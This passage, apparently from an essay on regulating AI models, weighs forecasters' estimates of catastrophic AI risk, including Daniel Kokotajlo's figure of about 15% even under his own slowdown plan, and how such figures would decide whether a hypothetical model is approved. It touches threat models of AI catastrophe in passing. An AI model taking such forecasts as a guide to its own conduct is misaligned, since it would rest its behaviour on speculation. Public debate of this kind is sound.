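Some forecasters would consider even 1 in 10 reasonable for the unsafe case. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt his own plan for slowing AI down. His figure covers all AI over more than one year, so it can't be converted directly into a risk for one model. But a regulator who gave even modest weight to his view would refuse the invented model under either limit, while one who trusted the 2% estimate would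 approve it for full release after a single review.
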